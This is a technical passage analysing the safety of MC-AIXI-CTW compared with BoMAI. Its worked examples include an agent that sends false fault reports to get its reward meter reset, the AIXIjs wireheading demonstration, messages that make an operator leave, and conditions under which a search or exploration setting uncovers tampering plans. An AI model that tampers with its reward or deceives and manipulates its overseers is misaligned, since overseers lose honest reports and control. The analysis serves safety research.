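Suppose an agent runs a parcel-sorting machine and receives one reward bit per cycle from a meter. Sorting (action 0) normally earns a 1 with probability 0.4. Sending a false fault report (action 1) normally earns a 0 in that cycle. But a technician in another building responds to the report by switching the meter to test mode, so the next reward is 1 whatever the agent does.

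To predict the reward, a tree needs the current action and the previous one. The previous reward lies between them in the history, so the previous action is the third most recent bit, and a depth of $D=3$ is enough. The tree that separates all eight contexts has a 7-bit code and a prior weight of 1/128. After 400 cycles of random actions with typical results, it has almost all of the posterior weight, and the next most probable tree is nearly 30 bits behind. In the cycle after a report, it gives a reward of 1 a probability of about 0.99. In other cycles, the probability is about 0.40 if the agent sorts and 0.01 if it reports.

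| Plan, starting after a cycle of sorting | Predicted reward over one cycle | Predicted reward over two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Sort every time | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Report, then do anything | 0.01 | 1.00 |

An agent that looks one cycle ahead sorts parcels, but one that looks two cycles ahead reports a fault. After that, reporting another fault has an expected reward of 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 over two cycles, while going back to sorting has an expected reward of 0.99 + 0.40 = 1.39. The agent therefore reports a fault in every cycle from then on.

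The technician and the meter appear nowhere in the tree, and its predictions are accurate. The environment is stationary, 1-Markov and ergodic, so the convergence results of Veness and colleagues apply to it. The agent's average reward, which is the measure those theorems use, is almost as high as possible. The agent also meets the safety condition that seemed suited to weak agents, that no hypothesis can compute what an action will cause in the outside world, because the tree only counts what followed earlier reports and does not compute the technician's response.

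A shorter context would not reliably prevent this. With $D=2$, the context does not include the previous action, so the tree attributes the technician's effect to whatever the agent did next. After the same 400 cycles, the estimated chance of a reward is about 70 per cent for sorting and 50 per cent for reporting, so the agent sorts. As it keeps sorting, the estimate for sorting falls towards the true 40 per cent. The estimate for reporting stays near 50 per cent because the agent collects no new data about it. The agent eventually sends a report because of a misattributed reward.

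A technician who took longer to arrive would be harder to exploit. In an environment with as many bits per cycle as Pacman, a 96-bit context covers only three earlier cycles, so a tree could not connect a report with a visit ten cycles later if nothing observable happened in between. But if one observation bit showed that a fault ticket was open and another showed the technician approaching, the tree could learn each short step separately and the planner could join them together. Only the planning horizon would then limit the length of the sequence.

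### Wireheading in AIXIjs

Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal or sensors. AIXIjs, a program that runs universal agents in a web browser, includes a demonstration of wireheading with a relative of AIXI. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used this software in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) to compare how such agents explore small mazes. The wireheading demonstration is in Aslanides's accompanying thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017).

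The agent moves around a grid, where it receives a reward of −1 for each step, −10 for hitting a wall, and 100 with a fixed probability from a hidden dispenser. One special tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that it receives the largest number the program can safely handle, roughly $10^{16}$, as every later reward. The agent plans with ρUCT and looks six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser at first, but went straight to the special tile once that tile came within six steps. Afterwards, it had no reason to prefer any action to another.

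The thesis presents this as an illustration and gives no scores averaged over repeated runs. The result also follows almost directly from the design, because the altered reward is about $10^{14}$ times the best ordinary one. It is mainly useful for showing how abruptly behaviour can change. Before the tile came within the agent's horizon, an observer would have seen only an ordinary search for reward.

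The agent in the demonstration did not use context trees, which were still unfinished in AIXIjs. It headed for the tile before visiting it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. MC-AIXI-CTW would have to find the tile by accident. Its fixed-length reward code would also limit the gain. In the cheese maze, 5 bits can encode values up to 31, so the maximum reward is 21 after subtracting the offset of 10, compared with 10 for finding the cheese.

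Neither difference offers much protection when the change is permanent. A single accidental visit would set all later rewards to the maximum, whether or not the agent had learned why.

### Stopping the plan at the end of the episode

BoMAI removes some of these incentives by ignoring all rewards after the current episode. MC-AIXI-CTW has no episodes, and its planning window moves forward one cycle after every action. If someone put MC-AIXI-CTW in BoMAI's sealed room and changed nothing else, the window would reach into the next episode.

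Suppose an episode lasts 100 cycles and the agent normally earns 0.5 per cycle. It has learned that a certain message makes the operator leave and arrange for a reward of 1 in every cycle of the next episode. As in BoMAI's design, leaving early sets the remaining rewards of the current episode to 0. With a planning window of eight cycles and three cycles left in the episode, working normally yields 8 × 0.5 = 4. Sending the message yields 0 for three cycles and 1 for each of the next five, a total of 5, so the agent sends it. With four cycles left the two plans tie, and with more than four, working normally is better.

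The remedy is to shorten the window near the end of the episode. If the episode ends at cycle $e$, the planner at cycle $t$ should look ahead

$$m_t=\min(m,\;e-t+1)$$

cycles. With three cycles left, normal work is then worth 1.5 and the message is worth 0. Veness and colleagues use the same formula in their theorem about value estimates, with the end of the agent's life in place of the end of the episode. Their error bound still holds after the change, because it only requires that no window be longer than a fixed maximum.

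This part of BoMAI's design does not depend on the model class. Under any model $\nu$, the planner now maximises at most

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\left[r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_e\right],$$

and later rewards do not appear in the expression. A plan that pays off only in a later episode is therefore worth nothing, whether $\nu$ is a context tree or a Turing machine.

The rest of the incentive argument needs more than a shorter window. In the parcel example, the technician changes the reward one cycle after the report, usually within the same episode. Only a barrier like BoMAI's room can keep such effects from returning before the episode ends. The model must also not wrongly predict that an outside effect will raise reward within the episode. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the agent acts on what it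 has learned.

Context trees could make this kind of mistake at the boundary between episodes. Suppose the agent happens to send the message in the last cycle of an episode, and the first reward of the next episode is 1. If nothing in the percepts marks the boundary, a tree records only that the message came before a high reward. It may then predict a high reward after the message in the middle of a later episode, and the agent may send it again. The operator would leave and the remaining rewards would be 0. Those rewards would correct the tree's prediction, but the operator would already have acted on the message. A designer can avoid the error by filling the context with a fixed string of bits at the start of each episode, so that no tree can connect a reward with an action from the previous episode.

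Context trees avoid the error that BoMAI's memory penalty targets, in which a model predicts the contents of the computer's memory long after the episode. MC-AIXI-CTW updates its counts when each reward bit arrives and does not later check whether someone has changed that bit. But anyone who could alter the counts could make any action look rewarding.

### What a limited search misses

ρUCT examines only a sample of possible futures, so the agent may fail to tamper with its reward simply because it has not found the plan. Suppose a trick takes five particular actions in a row, with four actions to choose from each time and no extra reward until the end. A random sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right one. With 500 simulations, the number that Veness and colleagues used during learning, random sampling would find the trick about 39 per cent of the time. With 25,000, the number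 the agent needed for near-optimal play in Tiger, it would almost certainly find it. The selection formula changes these figures somewhat, but an agent that behaves well with a small search budget may still behave differently with a larger one.

In a similar experiment in *AIXIjs*, the agent can repeatedly take a reward of 4 or forgo it for several cycles to collect 1,000. The agent had the true model, but its choices still depended on the constant $C$, which sets how much ρUCT explores during its search. With $C=0.01$ the agent kept taking the small reward. With $C$ between 0.05 and 0.5 it reliably collected the large one, and at 1 or above it did so only some of the time. A tampering plan that gives up a little reward now for much more later has the same structure, so whether an agent carries it out could depend on a setting that its designers chose for performance.

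Limited search can also miss dangers. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster according to the model, 125 simulations of that action will miss the disaster about 88 per cent of the time, and the planner's estimate will then leave it out, however large the penalty. Aslanides and colleagues warn that the short horizons feasible with this kind of planning produce short-sighted agents whose behaviour can be highly random. These errors make the agent less able to pursue any plan, including a harmful one, but they don't make its individual actions safe.

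### Random actions instead of a mentor

BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, while MC-AIXI-CTW explores by taking random actions. In Pacman and tic-tac-toe, the probability of a random action starts at 0.9999. With the Pacman settings, it declines so slowly that the agent takes about 100,000 random actions in total.

This much random exploration is enough to discover short tricks by accident. With four actions, a particular sequence of five would occur about 20 times, counting only cases where all five actions are random. A particular sequence of ten would have only about a 1 per cent chance of occurring. Random exploration can therefore find simple forms of tampering, but not most elaborate ones.

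Random actions do little lasting harm in a game that restarts. Elsewhere their effects may be irreversible, and Aslanides notes on the AIXIjs website that an agent may be unable to recover from a trap it could not have recognised beforehand. If one of four available actions leads to such a trap, an agent acting at random has a 0.3 per cent chance of avoiding it for 20 cycles. The theorem on self-optimising policies excludes this situation by assuming the agent can recover from every mistake.

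More systematic exploration could be worse. In *AIXIjs*, an agent that sought only information visited, on average, 98.8 per cent of the reachable tiles within 200 cycles when it used a flexible model of the maze. An agent this thorough would almost certainly enter a trap if the maze contained one. BoMAI measures expected information in much the same way, but uses it only to decide when to call the mentor.

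A designer could give MC-AIXI-CTW a mentor without changing its model class, but the KT estimators might undo some of the mentor's caution. In the parcel example, a mentor might sort parcels for 100 cycles, earn 40 rewards and never send a false report. The mixture would then predict a reward with probability 0.40 for sorting and about 0.44 for the untried report, because the empty leaves pull the estimate for the report towards 1/2. An agent that took over at that point would try the report. If sorting had earned a reward 80 per cent of the time, the same effect would have put the estimate for the report at about 0.69, below the 0.80 for sorting, and the agent would have kept sorting. Whether the agent follows the mentor's example therefore depends partly on how often sorting is rewarded.

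### Is there room for an optimisation daemon?

Cohen defined BoMAI with exhaustive planning, but in the 2019 discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* he expected a practical version to use Monte Carlo tree search or something better. He added that researchers would have to check whether such approximations break benignity. He thought they would most plausibly do so by giving "optimization daemons" a new opportunity to arise. These are unintended optimisers that form inside a system, for example when a search for good predictors selects a program that pursues goals of its own. Cohen left the question for later.

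Christiano asked in the same discussion whether the problem would be much easier for systems trained to predict than for systems trained to act, and he put the chance at between a third and a half. Cohen tentatively answered that daemons seemed about equally likely in both cases, since imitating a policy is also a form of prediction.

Neither the predictor nor the planner of MC-AIXI-CTW seems able to contain a daemon. A daemon can arise only from a process that selects among procedures that can pursue a goal. The predictor uses context tree weighting, which computes the average over all trees in its class exactly instead of searching for a good model, and no tree in that class can carry out a long computation. The planner, ρUCT, does search, but over sequences of actions. The program may keep part of the search tree for the next decision, but that part contains only average rewards and visit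 counts.

A sequence of actions could in principle build an optimiser outside the agent, for instance by typing a program into another computer. The plans in the experiments are far too short for this. The longest, measured in action bits, is nine moves of tic-tac-toe, which takes only 36 bits. If actions could print text, as in BoMAI, a single action could contain a program, but the context trees would still have to learn from experience that printing it led to reward.

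Learned rollouts need to be checked for daemons separately from the predictor. Veness and colleagues tried replacing ρUCT's random rollouts with a policy that used context tree weighting to predict the planner's own choices. This improved results in the cheese maze, and they report similar behaviour in the other problems they tested. Such a policy is still a mixture of context trees, so it has no more room for a daemon than the predictor does.

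A learned rollout policy does, however, strengthen existing habits. In the five-step trick, a random rollout has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the whole sequence. Suppose the agent has carried out the trick often enough for the learned policy to choose each correct step with probability 0.9. A rollout then follows the whole sequence 59 per cent of the time, about 600 times as often. The planner finds the trick more easily and uses it more, which gives the rollout policy more examples to learn from. An agent that had tampered with its reward only occasionally, because its search was weak, could start doing so routinely.

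Cohen's concern would apply directly to a neural network trained to choose the rollouts, because training would search a class of procedures that may be able to compute at length, even if the world-model still consisted of context trees. Veness and colleagues point out that the rollout policy has no effect on the value estimates as the number of simulations goes to infinity. With a few hundred or a few thousand simulations it can have a large effect, so a network that pursued a goal of its own could influence the agent's actions by making some plans look better than they are.
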